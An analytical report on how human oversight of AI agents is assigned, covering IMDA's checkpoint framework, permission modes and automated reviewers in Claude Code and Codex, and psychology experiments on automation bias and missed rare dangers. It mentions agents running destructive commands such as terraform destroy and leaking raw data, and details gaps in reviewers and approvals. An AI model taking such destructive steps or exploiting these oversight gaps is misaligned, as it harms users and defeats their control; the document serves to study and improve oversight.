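The invoice agent's ledger corrections are similar. A wrong entry made on Monday takes the accountant a minute to fix that day, but by Friday the finance director may have used the total to decide whether the company can afford a new warehouse. The severity of the error therefore depends on how soon someone notices it, and Wang and colleagues found that agents' errors can stay hidden for most of a run. Reviewing the log the next morning may be enough for a ledger error, but not if the agent's figures trigger an order overnight.

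### Could the company rate the worst case instead?

A cautious company could stop guessing and rate every action by the worst it could do. This would have put several of these cases in the right cell. Deleting remote branches, cancelling a job on a cluster and running "terraform destroy" can all do serious damage, so the company would require approval for all of them. (Approval might not have saved Grigorev's database, since he knew that the command was coming and let it run.)

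Almost every use of a general-purpose tool has a terrible worst case. A shell command that starts a script can do whatever the script does, including deleting a database. An agent that operates a browser can, as IMDA points out, take any action that a person could take with one, so a click might open a menu or confirm a purchase. When a user turns on Anthropic's automated reviewer, the software drops any standing permission for the agent to run any shell command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer.

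Suppose the invoice agent does all its work through a shell. All 500 actions then count as severe, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, so reading a file falls in the same high-severity, low-probability cell as paying a supplier. If the company requires human-in-the-loop for that cell, the accountant has to approve every action. At ten seconds per action, this takes about 83 minutes per task, much of it spent approving harmless reads and sums.

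A rating based on the worst plausible case can still be wrong if the rater is missing facts. PocketOS thought its token could only manage web domains, so its worst plausible case would probably have been a website that stopped loading.

Worst-case ratings are much more useful if the agent has only narrow tools. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't check tools that can only read or search, or edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control (a record of every change to the files). An invoice agent that can read records and email only the finance director has few ways to cause a disaster, and the company could probably list most of them. Even then, rating a file read as harmless covers only the reading. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent had to read the raw invoice rows before it could send them to the auditor.

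## How do current frameworks and agent products assign the modes?

In its framework for agents, Singapore's IMDA still treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, the two axes of the 2020 risk matrix, and lists factors that raise each. But it gives no grid or formula for combining the factors and doesn't attach an oversight mode to the result. Instead, it tells organisations to set checkpoints in an action chain where the agent has to stop for a decision. Companies that make agents have published similar rules for their own products, and few of those rules depend on an estimate of probability.

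### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies commented on it. Its impact factors include how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone can reverse its changes. Its likelihood factors include how freely the agent plans its own work, how complex the task is, and whether an outside company operates the agent. Access to external systems is both an impact factor and a likelihood factor, because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

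Most of the likelihood factors describe the agent or the task as a whole. The invoice agent is just as autonomous when it reads a bank record as when it pays a supplier, and the same vendor runs it both times, so the company can't use these factors to decide which of the agent's 500 actions need approval. It can use the impact factors, because they distinguish reading from writing and account for a payment being harder to reverse than a ledger entry.

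IMDA also replaces the three oversight modes with four levels of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
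- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The first three levels all put a human in the loop and differ mainly in how often the agent has to ask for approval. The fourth resembles human-on-the-loop but also covers agents that nobody is watching, because an audit afterwards is enough to satisfy it. A company that chooses "human-in-the-loop" therefore still has to decide which actions need approval.

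IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint. The first covers high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal case. The second covers irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. The third covers atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users set the fourth kind, for instance by requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

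Under the second rule, the invoice agent has to stop before it emails anyone. In the invoice company's matrix, the price leak fell in a mixed cell, so the emails went out while the accountant watched. IMDA's rule is safer because it doesn't depend on how likely a leak is. But it also stops the agent before 20 emails per task, nearly all of them harmless, and before every payment, however small.

IMDA suggests denying an agent's actions by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. It also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or modify an action and how long they take, because a very low override rate or very quick answers may mean that the approvers have stopped checking. A low override rate may also mean that the agent is behaving well.

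### How one company sorted its tickets

Dayos, the software company that rates its IT requests by type, gives the most detailed example of a company assigning modes under the framework. It scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It didn't score the probability of a mistake. IMDA reports the result as three tiers:

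- **Tier 1, 60% of tickets.** These are low in severity and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- **Tier 2, 30% of tickets.** These are moderate in severity and partly reversible, such as correcting how two systems exchange data. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
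- **Tier 3, 10% of tickets.** These are high in severity and hard to reverse, such as production deployments and security changes. The agent doesn't touch them.

Human-in-the-loop was the strictest option in PDPC's one-page summary of the old framework. Dayos uses it for the middle tier and bars the agent from the most dangerous work. That is sensible if the company doubts an engineer would catch every bad deployment the agent proposed.

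The tiers are not clear-cut. In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or pushes back, so the human in the loop may know nothing about IT. Tier 1 also includes "access requests" while Tier 3 includes "permission modifications", and giving someone access to a system could easily count as either. A password reset is also not fully reversible if an impostor asked for it. The company can reset the password again after the next audit, but by then the impostor may have had days to read the account's email.

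IMDA reports that replacing the old ticketing system saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licences. IMDA gives no error rates, so the case illustrates sorting by severity and reversibility but is not evidence that the tiers are set correctly.

MSD, a drug company, rates each agent on a five-level scale of agency, and the rating determines how much scrutiny the project gets before launch.

### What regulators require elsewhere

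Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The overseers must be able to intervene in a system's operation or stop it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, but probably not an ordinary invoice agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) discusses Article 14.

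The EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't prescribe one of the three modes. In some cases, a person with a working stop button could be enough. Article 14 also requires providers to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. This is a fairly weak requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

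These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, also focuses on the power to stop agents. In its AI safety framework, it calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations, as Bengio and colleagues report. In its 2026 guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends running the kill switch separately from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with it. IMDA also wants the surrounding system to enforce approvals where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt.

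### Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes by what the agent can do without prompting the user for approval. Manual mode allows only reading without a prompt, and a second mode also allows edits to files in the project folder. In plan mode, the agent studies the problem and writes a plan, which the user must normally approve before the agent can edit anything. "Don't ask" blocks every action that would have caused a prompt, which suits unattended automated jobs. "Bypass permissions" lets almost everything run and is meant only for isolated machines. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

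Manual mode is human-in-the-loop, and bypass mode is human-out-of-the-loop unless someone is watching. The other modes fit the three categories less well. "Don't ask" mode involves no human when the agent acts, but it is very restrictive because someone has already decided what the agent may do. Auto mode also has no human approver, but it still restricts the agent's actions.

Most Claude Code users now start in auto mode. Claude Code used to start in Manual, but in August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team plans, citing tests in which the automated reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. By late November, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that have set up Claude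 Code to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A company that installs Claude Code today gets a default oversight mode before it has rated any risks. Both the company and its employees can change the mode. Users can switch modes by pressing two keys, and some permission prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Anthropic notes that if an administrator makes Manual the default, users can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables auto mode.

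Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything and actions that the user has allowed in advance through narrow rules. The second covers edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and web requests. Anthropic originally gave the reviewer more than twenty rules for blocking actions, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
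- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

The list has since grown. It now includes "terraform destroy", the command that deleted Grigorev's course platform.

A user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific instructions. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) changes nothing, because the user must also name the branch. Even then, the approval covers only one action unless the user says otherwise. Adding a restriction is easier. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer has to find that instruction in the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if the software shortens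 a long conversation. To guarantee a block, the user has to write a deny rule, which the software around the model enforces.

Some of the rules use facts that a risk matrix doesn't include. The agent can delete a job on a computing cluster if it created that exact job earlier in the session, but the reviewer blocks deletions that go beyond the jobs the user named. These rules distinguish the two meanings of "cancel my job". Similarly, when the agent wants to run a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the software checks whether any exist and tells the reviewer, so the reviewer can judge how reversible the command is at that moment.

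In auto mode, a few actions still go to a person. For example, if the agent tries to delete the user's home folder from the terminal, Claude Code asks the user and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. It also goes back to permission prompts after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sorts actions mainly by where they take effect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls. A sandbox limits which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the internet, and an approval policy determines what happens when an action would go beyond those limits. With the usual settings, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in its working folder, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

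In its September 2026 user guide, *权限* ("Permissions"), OpenAI still suggests this arrangement for most tasks. OpenAI used to offer a stricter policy called "untrusted", under which only commands on a list of safe reads ran without approval. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI had retired this policy by the end of August.

The boundary is simple but only loosely related to harm. Codex can overwrite the only copy of a spreadsheet in its working folder without asking, but has to ask before running a command that downloads an exchange rate. OpenAI partly deals with this by checking whether the folder is under version control. If it isn't, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode, because the user might be unable to recover an old version.

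Users can also send approval requests to an automated reviewer, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. This changes who answers the requests but leaves the sandbox unchanged. The reviewer gives each request a risk level. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, while high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions outright.

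These levels resemble a risk matrix, but the reviewer assigns them to a particular request during the task, when it has access to the user's instructions and the agent's actions so far. According to OpenAI, the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Likelihood may well influence its judgment, but nobody has to supply a figure for it.

If the reviewer refuses a request, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry also goes to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

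### Other products

CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, sorts actions by tool. IMDA reports that the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards, because a shell command can do everything an edit can and much more. Tencent compensates with a monitor that requires new approval for suspicious commands, even if the user has already approved similar ones.

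CodeBuddy's monitor is one of the few features that respond to the chance that something is wrong with an action. For example, if a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds a part that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, gives developers two ways to involve a person. With user confirmation, the person approves or rejects the action. With return of control, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, the person can change the details or add missing information before the action goes ahead. If the invoice agent is about to send the right report to the wrong director, the accountant can correct the address instead of rejecting the email.

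Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, matched the three oversight modes most closely. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks altogether. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" required the user to supervise it actively, a rare case of a product enforcing human-on-the-loop oversight. Claude Code users can also watch the agent and interrupt it, but the software doesn't require them to watch.

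The table compares the main designs. "Needs a person" means that a person has to approve or supervise the action.

| Design | Runs freely | Needs a person | Refused | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos's ticket agent | Low-severity, reversible tickets, once the requester agrees | Partly reversible fixes | Production deployments and security changes | Dayos |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reads | Most edits, shell commands and network requests | Anything a deny rule covers | The user, within limits set by an administrator |
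| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads, edits in the project folder and anything the reviewer allows | Anything an "ask" rule covers, and deletion of critical folders | Actions the reviewer blocks, such as production deployments the user hasn't authorised | The user, within limits set by an administrator |
| Codex, asking the user | Reads, edits and routine commands in the working folder | Network access and edits elsewhere | Network destinations on a deny list | The user, within limits set by an administrator |
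| Codex, Auto-review | The same, plus requests the reviewer approves | Permission to control desktop apps | Critical-risk actions, and high-risk ones without enough authorisation | The user, but the organisation's policy takes priority |
| CodeBuddy | Reads | Edits, shell commands and network requests, until the user approves them for longer | Tools a deny rule covers | The user or organisation, for each project |
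| Operator | Ordinary browsing | Consequential actions and sensitive sites | Some high-risk tasks | OpenAI |

### What the designs sort by

The type of action matters in all of these designs, and the coding agents generally let reads run freely because reading changes nothing. Reversibility matters too. It is one of Dayos's three questions and the reason for one of IMDA's checkpoints, and it is why coding agents can edit files in a folder under version control. Another consideration is whether the action stays within a trusted area, such as the working folder or a list of approved websites. The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex also check whether the user authorised the particular action. None of these designs requires anyone to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm.

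Someone who favours the matrix could argue that trust is just a judgement of probability, and this is partly right. A file sent to an unknown website is more likely to be a leak than one sent to the company's own server, so a rule about unknown websites is a rough rule about likelihood. OpenAI applies this kind of rule in its own network policy for Codex, allowing the destinations it expects, blocking those it doesn't want and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. IMDA's checkpoint for atypical behaviour and CodeBuddy's monitor work on the same principle.

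But these rules use likelihood differently from a matrix. They are triggered by a visible feature of the action, such as an unfamiliar address, so the company doesn't need to estimate in advance how often the agent will make a mistake. A low probability also doesn't offset a high severity, so an agent's good record doesn't make a command to wipe a production database acceptable.

Companies consider the probability of mistakes more directly when they decide how much to relax the rules. Bengio and colleagues recommend reducing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Dayos likewise says it may automate some Tier 3 work once it has tested better safeguards. This approach is reasonable for common mistakes, but a good record provides little evidence about rare ones.

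Suppose the invoice agent has taken 1,000 actions without causing harm. If each action carried an independent 0.3% risk of harm, the agent would still have a 5% chance of such a record, so the company can't confidently rule out a risk that high. At that rate, a 500-action task would have a 78% chance of causing at least one harm. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 10% per task, the company would need about 14,200 harmless actions in a row. This also assumes that the company would have noticed any harm and that future tasks will resemble past ones.

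The products may also leave out probability because a company that sells a coding agent to millions of people can't know how likely a mistake is in each customer's systems or how much damage it would do. But its software can detect whether a command writes to a file outside the working folder. The designs may therefore sort actions by features like this because they are easy to check, not because they predict harm especially well.

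Bengio and colleagues find it significant that the major platforms "independently converged" on structured human oversight. This is some evidence that the approach is workable, but companies that compete for the same customers also copy each other. Contributors to their report include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The convergence is in how companies design oversight and does not show whether their designs prevent harm.

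Most of the detailed designs are also for coding agents, which are unusual in that version control makes many of their edits easy to undo. The invoice agent may have no similar way to undo changes to its ledger.

Cumulative violations are harder to catch with rules like these. A rule based on the type of action and a list of trusted recipients would let the agent in Hossain and colleagues' example send the auditor its file of raw invoice rows. One of Claude Code's current rules comes closer, because it blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that recipient, and the instruction "summary totals only" doesn't authorise the raw rows. The reviewer would still have to realise that the file contains them, which may be difficult because Claude Code removes the results of the agent's actions from the record it sends to the reviewer.

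## What do experiments show about people who check reliable automation?

A checkpoint prevents harm only if the person reviewing the action notices that something is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, mostly with pilots, baggage screeners and students doing simplified versions of those jobs. They found that people often miss the mistakes of a system that usually works, even when the evidence is in front of them.

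Researchers also describe automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system less than its possible failures warrant. It overlaps with automation bias. An example of complacency is the accountant no longer reading the invoice agent's log because it has been fine for months. It would be automation bias if the accountant approved a payment because the agent reported that it matched an invoice, without opening the invoice.

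### Failing to notice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some groups and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

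After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

So the participants could spot the failures, but they stopped doing so when other work competed for their attention. This is a problem for human oversight of agents, because people usually delegate a task to an agent so that they can do something else.

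Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) developed this explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of experiments on both problems. When several tasks compete, people take attention away from the automated one because it seems to need the least attention. This is often a sensible use of time until the automation fails. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They thought attention also explains much of automation bias.

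An experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how much people miss because they have automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always correct.

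The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without one.

Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company could fairly judge its oversight by this average if every event mattered equally, as with mislabelled ledger entries, but not if one of the six missed events was the leak of a supplier's prices.

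The students didn't overestimate the aid, either. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is apparently not enough to make people look for them.

### Following bad advice

The aid also gave each student six wrong instructions. For example, it reported that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed, nine followed all six and one followed none.

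Skitka calls these errors of commission, in which a person acts on automated advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it. The evidence is stronger for errors of omission because the students without an aid faced the same events and so serve as a comparison group. Those students could not receive bad advice, so there is no comparison for the 65% rate of commission errors, some of which may have been ordinary slips.

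Professional pilots make errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

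Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight expose people to different errors. An approver mostly errs by commission, because the agent has proposed an action and the easiest response is to let it go ahead. Someone who watches a running agent mostly errs by omission, because the agent does something wrong, nothing draws attention to it, and the watcher doesn't press "stop". An approver can also miss a problem because the agent never asked, perhaps because a permission rule let the action through. (The 65% and 41% don't show that approving is less safe than watching, since the students made the two kinds of error on different events.)

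Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They still followed more than half of the wrong instructions on average. Adding a second person made no significant difference. Neither did telling students they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. The second person was also doing multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

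Students followed fewer wrong instructions when their training explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on omissions, so such training may be more useful for people who approve an agent's actions than for people who monitor them.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the trained students still followed 43% of the bad advice. But a short briefing that cuts errors of commission by a third is worthwhile. A line on the permission prompt asking the accountant to check carefully would probably help much less, judging by the "Verify" label.

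### Rare dangers

An approver may also miss dangerous actions simply because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with displays that somewhat resembled X-rays of baggage. In their experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

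People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they need more evidence before reporting one, not because they get worse at recognising them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets became rare, searchers' sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell targets from everything else, did not reliably change. Their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before reporting a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

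A made-up example shows why the criterion matters so much. Suppose we could score how suspicious each of the agent's emails seems to the accountant. Harmless emails score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The accountant blocks every email that scores above a threshold. The catch rate is the share of dangerous emails blocked, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless emails blocked.

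| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

The accountant is equally good at telling the emails apart in both rows. But with the higher threshold, half the dangerous emails go out.

Raising the threshold is reasonable if dangers are rare and false alarms are expensive. But the invoice company faces a 9% monthly chance of a $1,000,000 leak, and its agent sends 20 emails a month (one task's worth), so the average expected loss is $4,500 per email. It is worth spending a few dollars to check the recipient and attachment of every email. The experiments suggest that an accountant who has never seen a leak will instead tend to approve emails more readily.

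The true effect may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to analyse. But the direction of the effect seems fairly secure, because it holds across very different tasks, from finding letters to reading medical images.

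The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues note that in some experiments where people classified items one by one without feedback, the effect reversed, and people started to include milder cases in a category as it became rarer. An approver who never learns which actions were dangerous might therefore become more suspicious instead of less. But approvers do get crude feedback, because usually nothing bad happens after they click "approve". If they take that as confirmation, they may behave more like the people who got feedback. Visual search experiments can't show which tendency is stronger for permission prompts.

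Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, well above the 0.1% risk per action in the invoice agent's example. For rarer targets, Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game was not a controlled experiment, and the rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, but the gap is large enough to worry anyone who relies on a person to catch a one-in-a-thousand action.

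### Errors people can take back

Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. People who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. Others could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. They missed 4% and 10% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had often noticed the tool just as they pressed the button for "no tool".

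This suggests a simple safeguard for agents. The software could wait a few seconds after each approval before it sends the email, and show a "cancel" button in the meantime. The accountant could then catch a misclick, or a wrong name they notice just after approving. A delay won't help an accountant who never looked at the recipient or doesn't know that the attachment is confidential.

Fleck and Mitroff thought their result might not apply to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, because their own participants answered in under three seconds on average. Approvers are probably more like the participants when clicking through a run of routine prompts, and more like the radiologists when reading a plan for a database migration. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers another explanation for misses, and a "cancel" button would do little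 for an approver whose mind had wandered.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that left the low-prevalence effect in place, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

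Changing the question worked better. The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But people then pick an item on every display, even when there is no target, and the effect returned when they had to decide whether that item was really a target. An accountant could similarly pick the most worrying of the 20 emails in each task. That would ensure at least one close look per task, but the accountant would still have to decide whether to send that email.

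### Ignoring prompts and warnings

Computer users had been dismissing security prompts for years before agents started to produce them. Older versions of Android, for example, listed an app's permissions, such as sending text messages that cost money, before installing it. The user could read the list and cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether people paid attention to these lists of permissions. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported the main figures in a talk. In an online survey, 17.5% of users said they looked at permissions. In a laboratory experiment, 17% looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know the permissions existed.

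Researchers often attribute such results to habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. That is plausible here, but the figures show only that attention was low, not that it had fallen over time. Some users may never have read a permission list.

People don't ignore all browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, they clicked through a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's.

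Akhawe and Felt concluded that the design of a warning can make a big difference. The two browsers have different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. Clicking through is also not always a mistake, since a certificate warning may appear only because the website's owner forgot to renew the certificate. But the results are evidence against the idea that people will dismiss any warning regardless of its design.

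Permission prompts have a disadvantage compared with malware warnings because an agent in a strict mode asks about nearly everything, while a browser shows a warning when it has evidence of danger. The prompts are more like the Android list, which appeared for harmless and harmful apps alike.

### How much applies to agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the older research applies fully to agents. They point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also its user, who has their own goal and wants the work finished. Competing tasks like these produced complacency on the flight simulator. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't measure the size of these effects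 for agents. Anthropic has tested approvals directly in a study of 1,053 people.

The competition for attention and the rarity of serious errors very probably carry over to people who approve agents' actions, but the error rates don't. The students lost nothing if they missed a gauge in the simulator, while an accountant who approves a fraudulent payment may lose their job. The students also had to respond within ten seconds while steering, and most approvers can take longer. Both differences should make approvers more careful than the students, although the pilots were also professionals and most of them still shut down the engine.

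Other differences make the approver's job harder. Skitka's students could always find the right answer by looking at a gauge they knew was correct. Approvers often have no such gauge, and paying closer attention doesn't help if the facts they need aren't on the screen. Grigorev, for example, could not have told from the command alone which state file Terraform was using.

An agent, unlike the simulator's aid, can also explain its actions. An explanation might help the approver spot a bad reason, but it may also make a bad action look sensible. The proposal to run "terraform destroy", for example, came with a logical explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and other research in which people took fluent writing as a sign that a chatbot was accurate.

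### Planting test actions

Airports have long dealt with rare targets by adding fake ones. A threat image projection system occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use them to keep screeners alert and to identify those who miss too much. The US Transportation Security Administration also used the results to plan its training, according to its web page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009.

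A company could do something similar by occasionally showing the accountant a permission prompt for a bad action, such as emailing a price list to a competitor. The software would have to block the planted action even if the accountant approved it.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. Adding 50 test displays, each with a T and feedback, raised the share of real targets that students found, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a later experiment with two possible targets, tests raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

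However, when students had to look for both T and O but the tests contained only one of these letters, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes similar to the planted target but did not make them search more of the display. An accountant who keeps seeing planted duplicate invoices may therefore get better at spotting duplicates but still miss confidential attachments. The company would have to plant many kinds of dangerous action, and it can't plant kinds that nobody has thought of.

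Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

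The tests also take time. Becker and colleagues added one test for every five real displays. At that rate, an accountant who approves all 500 of the invoice agent's actions would answer another 100 prompts, adding about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the tests help by making targets seem more common, not by giving feedback. Using fewer tests would therefore save time but might not make dangerous actions seem common enough to help.

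Planted actions may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. The company knows which of these prompts the accountant should have rejected, so it can estimate the catch rate directly, which it can't do from an override rate. The estimate is rough at first, since if the accountant rejects 15 of 20 planted actions, the true catch rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%.

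The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that some projected threats look artificial, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, the accountant could pass every test just by learning to spot the planted emails, for example by an odd supplier name or an invoice number from the wrong year.

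## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

In a test of 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command when a coding agent seemed to ask for permission to run it. Anthropic published the result in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

A research vendor recruited paid testers for a coding study, which they did in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

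The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to Anthropic, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

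| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

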